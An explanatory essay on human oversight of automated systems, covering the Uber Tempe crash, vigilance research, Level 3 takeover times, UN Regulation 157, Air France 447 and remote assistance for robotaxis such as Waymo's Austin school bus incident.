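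Even true alarms can be useless if there are too many of them. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor began to lose cooling water. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. There were so many because the fault had upset a lot of connected equipment, much of which had its own alarm. The control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. The staff took more than two hours to shut off the leak, partly because of the alarms but also because a panel light had misled them into thinking the valve was closed.

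Alarms also share the basic limit of written rules, since a situation that nobody thought of may not trigger one.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. One employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the final seconds in detail.

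| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that the object will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
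| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

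The software was not designed to handle people crossing in the middle of a block, but the company knew that people did this. It trained its operators to look out for them, and operators told investigators that such crossings were routine. The company was therefore relying on its operators to cover a gap that it could have foreseen.

Uber added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms, in which its developmental system would brake hard for hazards that were not there. During the delay, the system held back emergency braking while the software checked the hazard or the operator took control. The operator got no alert when the delay began. If the hazard remained after one second and the system's maximum permitted braking could not prevent a crash, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert. Uber had also told operators to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent.

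The NTSB found that the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. Cabin video showed her looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In about the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this.

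An alarm had worked well earlier in the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the driving system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But it did not warn her about the pedestrian until 0.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time to prevent the crash. This estimate is a reconstruction, but it draws on night-time visibility checks at the site and braking tests with the car.

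Uber had removed two other safeguards. Volvo had built the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched these off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got broadly similar results on a test track.

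The other safeguard was a second employee. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road while another sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet to make recording simpler. This let the company run more test cars, but it left nobody to notice if the driver stopped watching the road.

A camera had been filming her, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy. Nine lost their jobs and nine had further training. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

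The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The timing fits complacency better than a vigilance decrement. She had set up the phone before leaving the garage, and her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She had also completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. But choosing to watch television goes further than neglecting a gauge while doing other assigned work, so the laboratory finding can explain only part of her behaviour, and it doesn't settle how much she is to blame.

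### Keeping the watcher's attention

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and began monitoring the operator's attentiveness in real time. Real-time monitoring could have responded to the 26.5-second look away from the road on the first lap, well before the pedestrian appeared. The old camera only recorded footage that someone might review later, so it could not alert the operator during the drive.

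It is much harder to detect whether someone who is looking at the road understands what is happening. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tested how much sensors could reveal about this understanding. They recorded 31 participants' eye movements, brain activity, heartbeat, breathing and skin response during a 24-minute aircraft simulation, which they paused 12 times to test the participants' situation awareness with questions.

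The researchers scored their models' predictions with Q², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The models scored 0.36 for overall situation awareness, 0.26 for anticipating what would come next, 0.14 for perceiving the current state and 0.00 for comprehending it. Eye tracking and brain recordings were especially useful for predicting the overall score. A car could use an eye-tracking camera, but brain sensors would be awkward for everyday drivers. Based on these results, a monitor could plausibly help when a driver looks away from the road, but could not reliably tell when a driver had misunderstood what was in front of the car.

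Giving watchers a secondary task may keep them alert, but it also competes for their attention. A tablet that takes an operator's eyes off the road is a poor choice. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks at a time for 10 minutes while participants did the other two by hand. Participants later reported noticing only 50 per cent of the planted irregularities in automated tracking, 40 per cent in gauge monitoring and 25 per cent in fuel management. Automation improved their performance on some of the manual tasks, and they did no worse when they took the automated task back. Returning a task to manual control at intervals may therefore be more useful than adding unrelated work, at least when the intervals are short.

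Displays that use more than one sense can reduce the need to look at the right screen at the right moment. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, gave 18 participants a vest that vibrated to show the direction of approaching vehicles or drones. With drones, average self-rated awareness rose from 16.0 with screens alone to 21.5 with vibration, whether or not the screens were on. The vest did not significantly raise workload, but with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a small increase.

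The participants in these trials did not have to keep a long watch, because about ten seconds into each trial a sound signalled that a hazard was coming. The simulator also had the location of every hazard, so the vest never missed one. On a real vehicle, a vest could signal only the hazards that the vehicle's sensors and software had identified. It might help a supervisor notice those hazards, but it would not help if the software had misread the situation.

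Ordinary drivers face the same problem with Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which still require them to watch the road. The NTSB cited driver inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of two crashes involving these systems, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018. Many drivers use these systems for months or years, but the vest and sensor experiments were each laboratory sessions of two hours or less. We therefore cannot tell from them whether such aids would still hold a driver's attention after months without a failure.

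### Whether the laboratory exaggerates

One objection to vigilance research is that people do badly because the tasks are artificially dull, and that watching a pointer for a double step is nothing like driving through a city. This objection has good experimental support. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and his associates in which participants monitored between six and 36 sources of signals for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all. Extensive practice can also keep performance steady. But Jerison found that performance declined more when people monitored three displays instead of one, so making a task more complex does not always help. Adams's participants also missed signals throughout, although they did not get much worse over time.

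The objection applies much less to complacency, which appeared in the busier task in the gauge experiments. People monitored the gauges well when that was their only task and badly when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

Lapses also occur outside the laboratory, though the field evidence does not establish how common they are. The wartime radar crews were searching for real submarines and still missed more of them as time passed. The 18 Uber operators caught using phones were working on public roads. That number is probably an undercount, since supervisors checked videos infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation.

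Supervised test cars had a better record than the Tempe crash alone suggests. Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its system driving, from September 2016 to March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in only two, and in one of those the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. These records do not separate the operators' successes from the software's, so they cannot show how well the operators kept watch.

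But they are compatible with a fairly poor watch. An operator who looks away briefly can often still respond to a hazard that leaves two to four seconds, and most looks away do not coincide with a hazard. In the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, seven of the operator's 23 looks down lasted at least three seconds. An operator could keep looking down like that for many trips before a long look coincided with a hazard that the software had misjudged.

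## Taking over control at short notice

Uber's test driver was supposed to watch the road throughout the trip, but the driver of a Level 3 car may read or play a game until the car issues a takeover request. The driver then has a few seconds to start driving again. How long this takes depends a great deal on what counts as having taken over.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the driver is playing a game on a tablet when the takeover request sounds. The driver has to notice the sound, look up, put the tablet down, and return hands and feet to the controls. The driver must then work out what is happening on the road, choose between braking and steering, act, and bring the car back to a steady path. These steps can overlap or happen in a different order. For example, a startled driver may brake before understanding the situation.

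Most experiments measure the takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate action. In their review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report the usual test of "deliberate": the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees, or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10 per cent of its travel. The time budget is how long the driver has before the system reaches its limit, which may be a crashed car in the lane or simply the end of the lane markings. The difference between the two is what Liang and colleagues call the takeover buffer:

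takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

If the time budget is 7 seconds and the driver first brakes after 3, the buffer is 4 seconds. A negative buffer means the driver acted too late. Liang and colleagues favour a small positive buffer, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. But the buffer is measured from the driver's first action, when the driver may still not know what is behind or beside the car, so a positive buffer does not show that the driver had enough time to understand the situation.

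### Five seconds or seven

*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports an early and influential experiment that compared two time limits for taking over control. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator, where the car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while they did a visual search task on a screen. They told the participants that the system was flawless and would alert them if they needed to take over. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed an accident. The takeover request sounded at the same moment, either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would hit the wreck. A separate group drove the same route by hand.

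Drivers who braked did so after 2.06 seconds on average with the 5-second warning, and after 3.10 seconds with the 7-second one. Those with the longer warning used about half of the two extra seconds to decide and kept the other half for the manoeuvre. At 120 km/h, the drivers with the shorter warning covered about 69 metres before they braked and had 98 metres left.

Drivers who took over from the automation drove more roughly than people driving by hand. Their peak acceleration, which reflects both hard braking and sharp steering, averaged 6.8 m/s² with the shorter warning and 5.7 m/s² with the longer one, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² for people driving by hand. Only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. Nobody hit anything in the middle lane because the experimenters had left it empty, but a car in the blind spot could have turned those lane changes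 into crashes.

The groups were small, with only five and eight people in the manual comparison, and the difference in peak acceleration between the two warnings could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people drive more roughly after taking back control from automation than that two more seconds of warning make their driving smoother.

### Looking at the road and understanding it

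*Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* (Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, 2017) timed more of the steps in a takeover. The researchers tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator without motion. Some drove by hand, some monitored the automation, some read newspaper articles on a tablet and some played Tetris, chosen because it is hard to put down. Each driver met five takeover situations. The table shows when 90 per cent of the heavily distracted drivers had completed each step, and how far a car still travelling at 120 km/h would have gone by then.

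| Step | Seconds after the request | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3 to 4 | 100 to 133 m |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6 to 7 | 200 to 233 m |
| Automation switched off | 7 to 8 | 233 to 267 m |
| First looks at the mirror and the speedometer | 12 to 15 | 400 to 500 m |

By these figures, many drivers probably had control of the car for several seconds before checking their speed or what was behind them. These glances are only a rough sign of situation awareness, and people driving by hand also took time to make them. Kuehn and colleagues put the delay due to distraction and automation at up to 5 seconds.

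Some of their results are more reassuring. Collisions and near misses were about as common after a takeover as in manual driving. When something critical happened just after the takeover request, drivers who had been using automation braked as promptly as manual drivers and kept at least as much distance from the car in front. Heavily distracted drivers also drove somewhat slower after taking over, which suggests caution.

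Psychologists had found a gap between seeing and understanding long before Level 3 cars went on sale. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. Those who had relied on automation knew the basic facts about as well as people who had worked by hand, but were worse at judging what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because the users had gone from working with information to passively receiving it.

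This effect depends on which part of the task is automated. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people run a simulated control task with different parts automated. People recovered worse from a failure when the machine had been carrying out the actions. But their situation awareness was higher when the machine chose between options, apparently because they had less to do. A Level 3 car automates both choosing and acting, and its driver usually has something else to look at.

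### What lengthens a takeover

Because so many of the experiments are small, pooling them gives a better idea of what affects takeover time. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

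Much of that range comes from differences in how much time the drivers had. The longest average comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers no reason to hurry. In studies that compared two time budgets directly, drivers with the longer one took 1.35 seconds more on average. Drivers may therefore be slow because they checked the mirrors and adjusted the seat first, or fast because they panicked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for short takeover times.

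In direct comparisons, drivers took 1.33 seconds longer to take over when they were holding a device. They responded 1.41 seconds faster to a request with sound or vibration than to one they could only see, though few studies had tested this. Age made no consistent difference, perhaps because older drivers are slower to react but more willing to step in.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which each condition multiplies the expected time by a fixed factor. For an urgent request with sound, made to a driver who is looking at something else but has empty hands and no other traffic to consider, the model gives 2.15 seconds. A handheld device multiplies that by 1.26 and other traffic by 1.20, so with both the estimate is

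2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds

Averages like this are a poor basis for setting a time budget, because crashes come from the slowest drivers. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 370 would then take more than 10 seconds. If a million cars each issued one request a month, about 2,700 takeovers a month would take that long. These numbers are illustrative, but long tails do occur. The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show* reports on simulator tests by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in which people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to switch to manual control. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data cannot establish a safe budget, since the dangerous cases include a driver who has fallen asleep.

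### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, which may make them slower than they would be on a road. They also know they are in an experiment about automated driving, so they expect something to happen, which probably makes them faster.

Drivers take over faster when they expect to be asked. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers were 1.00 second faster the second time they had to take over, and 0.54 seconds faster when they could anticipate the request. Gold and colleagues showed participants the request during a practice drive, then issued a real one within about 15 minutes. Kuehn and colleagues used drives of around five minutes. Experiments this short cannot reproduce the situation of an owner who has commuted for months without a request.

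The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. In Kuehn's experiment, the simulated car stopped by itself if the driver had not taken over within 10 seconds. It sometimes had to stop, even though the drivers were awake, briefed and expecting to be asked to take over.

Data from real cars show faster takeovers. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose drivers averaged between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These appear to have been test drivers, whose job was to be ready, which probably explains their speed. Kuehn and colleagues say that simulator times correlate well with times in real vehicles. This is a good reason to trust simulator comparisons, such as that between empty hands and a handheld tablet, but a weaker reason to trust the exact number of seconds.

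Recent work tries to fit the takeover warning to the driver and the road. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator studies, one with 37 people on warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, and another with 29 people on where to display the request. It recommends longer warnings on the windscreen for harmless events in complex surroundings, and shorter warnings on a lower screen for hazards in simple surroundings. The first recommendation is sensible, but the second is harder to accept as a rule for real roads. The simulator timed how soon people pressed a button on the steering wheel, which doesn't show that they had understood the hazard. There is also little reason to delay a warning by eight seconds if the car detects the hazard 12 seconds ahead.

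### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It is much narrower than the UN rules for driverless systems adopted in June 2026. When the UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation 157 in 2020, the maximum speed was 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but the systems on sale have had lower limits. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, certified in 2022, began with a limit of 60 km/h, and the 2025 version reaches 95 km/h on German motorways, according to *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control Use* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025).

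The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". If the point where the car will reach its limit is known in advance, for example a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point even if the driver doesn't respond. If something unplanned happens, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. It keeps driving in the meantime, and within 4 seconds it must make the warning more insistent.

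If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It may do so no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, except in a severe failure, when it may begin at once. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, normally in its own lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres a second, so the distance it needs is

36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 361 + 163 = 524 metres

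The same calculation gives about 350 metres at 95 km/h and 200 metres at 60 km/h, which partly explains why the first systems were for traffic jams.

The car can allow 524 metres for a motorway exit that is on its map, but not for a mattress in the lane that its sensors detect at 200 metres. At 130 km/h, it reaches the mattress in five and a half seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car itself to brake or steer when a collision is imminent, without relying on the driver.

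The car must also check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, using signs such as blinking and deliberate head movements. It can therefore start warning a sleeping driver before the driver has to take over, which deals with some of the extreme cases in the takeover data. Germany's Road Traffic Act lets the driver turn away from the traffic, but requires the driver to stay alert enough to take over without delay on request, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to implement fully in the second half of 2027, also gives the person behind the wheel a period to respond to a transition demand.

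### Air France 447

Having more than ten seconds does not guarantee a good takeover. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what happened next from the flight recorders in its final report (2012).

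Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure an aircraft's airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. One co-pilot said almost at once that he had the controls. Most driving experiments measure how quickly a person takes over, and by that measure his response was excellent.

When the autopilot disconnected, the engines were working but the speed readings were temporarily unreliable. Holding roughly the same pitch and thrust would have kept the aircraft flying. The pilot instead pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. About 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot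 mostly kept pulling back on the stick.

The wrong speed readings lasted about a minute at most, but by then the aircraft was stalling. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling and his two colleagues could not explain what was happening. The stall warning had also become misleading. The computers rejected the angle measurements whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning even though the stall had worsened. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back, as if lowering the nose had been the mistake. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died. According to the BEA, the crew never identified the stall.

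The crew noticed the disconnection and took the controls within seconds, but more than four minutes later they still had not worked out what the aircraft was doing. They had less time than that to correct the problem, because within the first minute the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. The BEA also found that neither co-pilot had trained for this failure at high altitude, so skill mattered as much as time. Crews on other flights had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely, so we cannot judge from this accident how often such a takeover fails.

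### Mode confusion

The failure of the speed readings affected the flight control software as well as the autopilot. In its normal mode, the A330's software limits the angle of the wings to the air, so a pilot can pull the stick all the way back without stalling. Without reliable speeds, the software switched to a mode called "alternate law", which lacks this protection, so the same movement could stall the aircraft.

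Mode confusion happens when a person acts as if a machine were in one mode while it is in another. A driver who thinks lane-keeping is on when only cruise control is running may let go of the wheel. In the Airbus, a pilot who assumed the normal protection still applied could have thought pulling back was safe. The co-pilot who was not flying did read "alternate law" aloud from a screen. But the recording does not prove what the co-pilot who was flying believed, and some of his actions are also consistent with a fear of flying too fast.

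The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer, may have added to the confusion. The bars disappeared and came back several times. At one point they returned in a mode for maintaining the steep climb the aircraft was already in, so a pilot who followed them would have kept the nose up.

A slip in one setting can have the same result even when nothing has failed. An Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. Slides by SA Technologies, a consultancy founded by Endsley, list a possible mode error in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees is a descent of about 850 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as intended.

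Mode confusion is a particular risk during a takeover because the mode changes just as the person returns to the task. Kuehn and colleagues recommend that the automation stay active until the driver has clearly signalled readiness. This removes one source of confusion, because the driver never takes over a car that nobody is steering. The A330's autopilot could not stay active until the pilots were ready, because it had lost the data it needed to fly.

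### Skipping Level 3 or keeping it

Some engineers and psychologists would leave out the level of automation that relies on takeovers. Halin and colleagues cite Young and Stanton's "cliff-edge" principle, under which designers automate a task only once the system can do it fully and reliably, and until then only assist the driver. Waymo came to a similar view from experience. Its chief executive told reporters in 2017 that the project had dropped a feature requiring drivers to take back control after tests in which people napped, put on make-up and used their phones.

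The argument for skipping Level 3 is that it relies on drivers to take over when needed, yet its main attraction is that they can stop paying attention. The less attention they pay, the longer they need to understand the road when they have to take over. Better warnings get their hands on the wheel sooner, but have much less effect on how soon they understand what is happening.

Defenders of Level 3 can reply that a well-designed car stays safe without a quick response from the driver. It requests a takeover early, keeps driving while it waits, and stops if nobody responds. Most of its requests will be for events it can predict, such as an exit or the end of a traffic jam, so it can easily give drivers even the 15 seconds in Kuehn's results. Skipping Level 3 may also leave people with Level 2 systems for many more years. Many drivers supervise these systems badly, and the systems are not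 required to be able to stop safely on their own.

This reply is strong for slow traffic and foreseeable limits. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 200 metres from the takeover demand to a standstill, and a car that stops in a jam is mostly a nuisance. On a fast motorway, a car standing in its lane endangers the people behind it, so a prompt takeover still matters.

The reply is much weaker for situations the car was not built to handle. One of Kuehn and colleagues' conditions for a safe takeover is that the car identifies every situation requiring one early enough for the driver to respond. Their simulated car met this condition because they had programmed it to. On a real road, a car that misreads a police officer's wave issues no transition demand, so the driver does not get the 10 seconds. Because the driver is allowed to read, they are also less likely than the driver of a Level 2 car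 to notice the officer.

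## Advising a vehicle from a distance

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so when its software cannot interpret a situation, it can send a question to a remote worker. This should avoid many of the problems with takeovers, because nobody has to regain control within seconds. But the worker still has to be free when the question arrives and answer it correctly.

### Assistance, driving and monitoring

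Unlike remote driving, remote assistance leaves the vehicle in control of its own movements. Remote monitoring means watching vehicles continuously to spot problems that they have not reported. A remote monitor is probably as prone as any other supervisor to lose attention during a long watch.

Much of the public information about this work comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who has criticized how the industry uses remote workers. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with Aurora's letter (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) presents the office's own conclusions.

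Six of the companies told Markey their staff do not drive vehicles remotely, but Tesla said its staff can do so as a last resort. A Tesla operator can take control only if the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

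Waymo also says that its agents do not monitor cars. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) says about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, so they could hardly watch every car continuously anyway. Without monitoring, an agent learns of a problem only if the car sends a request, and the cars that drove into freeway construction zones may not have sent one. Zoox told Markey that its staff do monitor its fleet but get involved only when a car requests help.

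### How a request works

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software cannot determine which lane the cones close, so it sends a request. Waymo's system assigns the request to an available human agent whom the company has certified for that type of question. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The agent then indicates which lane is closed. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it, such as a detour into a private driveway to let a lorry through.

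The software compares the advice with what the car's sensors currently detect, and may follow it, wait or reject it. In one video Waymo published, the car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

A Waymo may keep moving while it waits for an answer. Its software keeps working on the problem, and Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. The car also sends some requests as an extra check when it could confidently proceed. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".

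Motional's cars stop and send a proposed plan with their request for help, so the agent can approve the plan or suggest another. The kind of help they need has changed as the software has improved. In 2022 about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions involved steering round unusual stationary obstacles, and by early 2026 that share had fallen to about 6 per cent. A change in share does not show whether the cars need help less often overall.

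### What the companies disclosed

Markey asked each company about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker. The table shows the one-way figures his office published, with a dash where it published none.

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case | Where the staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms | Michigan |
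| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | – | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | United States |
| Tesla | – | – | Texas, California |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | – | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | United States |

Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. With that delay, the remote driver of a car going 30 miles an hour would see it 4 metres behind its actual position. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour, the gap would be 1.3 metres. The limit therefore makes sense, but it is harder to judge because Tesla did not give Markey its latency.

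For remote assistance, Markey's office says that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency, but it argues that delays of this size could leave a vehicle with outdated advice in a dangerous situation. It particularly criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines. Waymo's figures show a longer delay from there, but the difference is only about a fifth of a second over a round trip, and the whole exchange takes several seconds because a person has to look and think. The extra delay will rarely matter if the car is standing still.

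The companies also say that their vehicles do not rely on remote staff to avoid collisions. A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 is consistent with that claim. A nine-year-old crossed quickly between stopped vehicles, and a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour hit her, causing minor injuries. The car braked by itself, and an agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

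Markey's office has a stronger case on qualifications. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo says it trains them on the road rules where its cars operate, retrains all agents every six months and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team based in the United States. This may well be enough, but outsiders cannot check because Waymo has not published error rates for each centre.

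May Mobility requires its remote staff to take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. Most of these workers answer requests instead of keeping watch, so the vigilance research only partly applies to them.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help. Markey's office believes they are hiding how autonomous their vehicles are. Waymo answered that the number of requests is not material, because its software resolves most of them without human help, and that publishing it would help competitors. May Mobility added that companies do not count requests in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. These objections give some reason not to rank companies by their number of requests, but a company could still publish how many requests its staff answer and how long the answers take at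 the busiest times. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how close its staff are to the most requests they can handle.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7.55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo was coming the other way on the undivided road, where Texas law required it to stop, and it was the first vehicle that stopped.

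According to NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

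The software had acted correctly before it received any advice. The person advising it then made a mistake, and the deferral rule represents the chance of such a mistake as h. It is harder to explain why the car followed the advice. All seven companies assured Markey that their software would not act on unsafe advice, and his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on that assurance.

Part of the explanation may be that software can check some kinds of advice much better than others. If an agent proposes a path through a cyclist, the sensors detect the cyclist and the software can reject the path. In Austin, the agent supplied information that the software had requested, presumably because its own reading was uncertain. The software therefore had little basis for detecting that the answer was wrong.

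Even so, software can weigh an answer against what it already has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car stops for 1,000 buses like this one and that 800 of them have active signals. Agents give the wrong answer in 2 per cent of cases. They will wrongly answer "No" for 16 of the 800 active buses, and rightly answer "No" for 196 of the other 200. Of the 212 times that the car gets a "No", it will be wrong to proceed in

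16 / 212 ≈ 7.5 per cent

of cases. That is far too high when the alternative is to wait a little longer for a bus to pull away. If the car put the question to a second agent, and the two agents' mistakes were independent, the figure would fall to about 0.2 per cent. In practice two agents looking at the same video might make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller. Waymo has not explained how its software weighed the agent's answer in Austin.

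The NTSB's account does not establish what the agent saw, so any explanation for the agent's answer is a guess. The tools Waymo described in 2024 would have let the agent watch live video and rewind it. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the stop arms were on the side of the bus nearer the Waymo. But the three vehicles that went by in the lane beside the bus could have briefly blocked the view, and seeing other drivers pass might have suggested to the agent that the bus was not loading. The question also combined two, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could have been an answer to either. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which may encourage quick answers.

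Two of the explanations that Markey's office raises look less likely. The office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence, but the agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents with foreign licences work abroad. It also asks whether high latency gave the agent outdated information, but the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the agent's answer. Five other vehicles, apparently with human drivers, also passed the bus.

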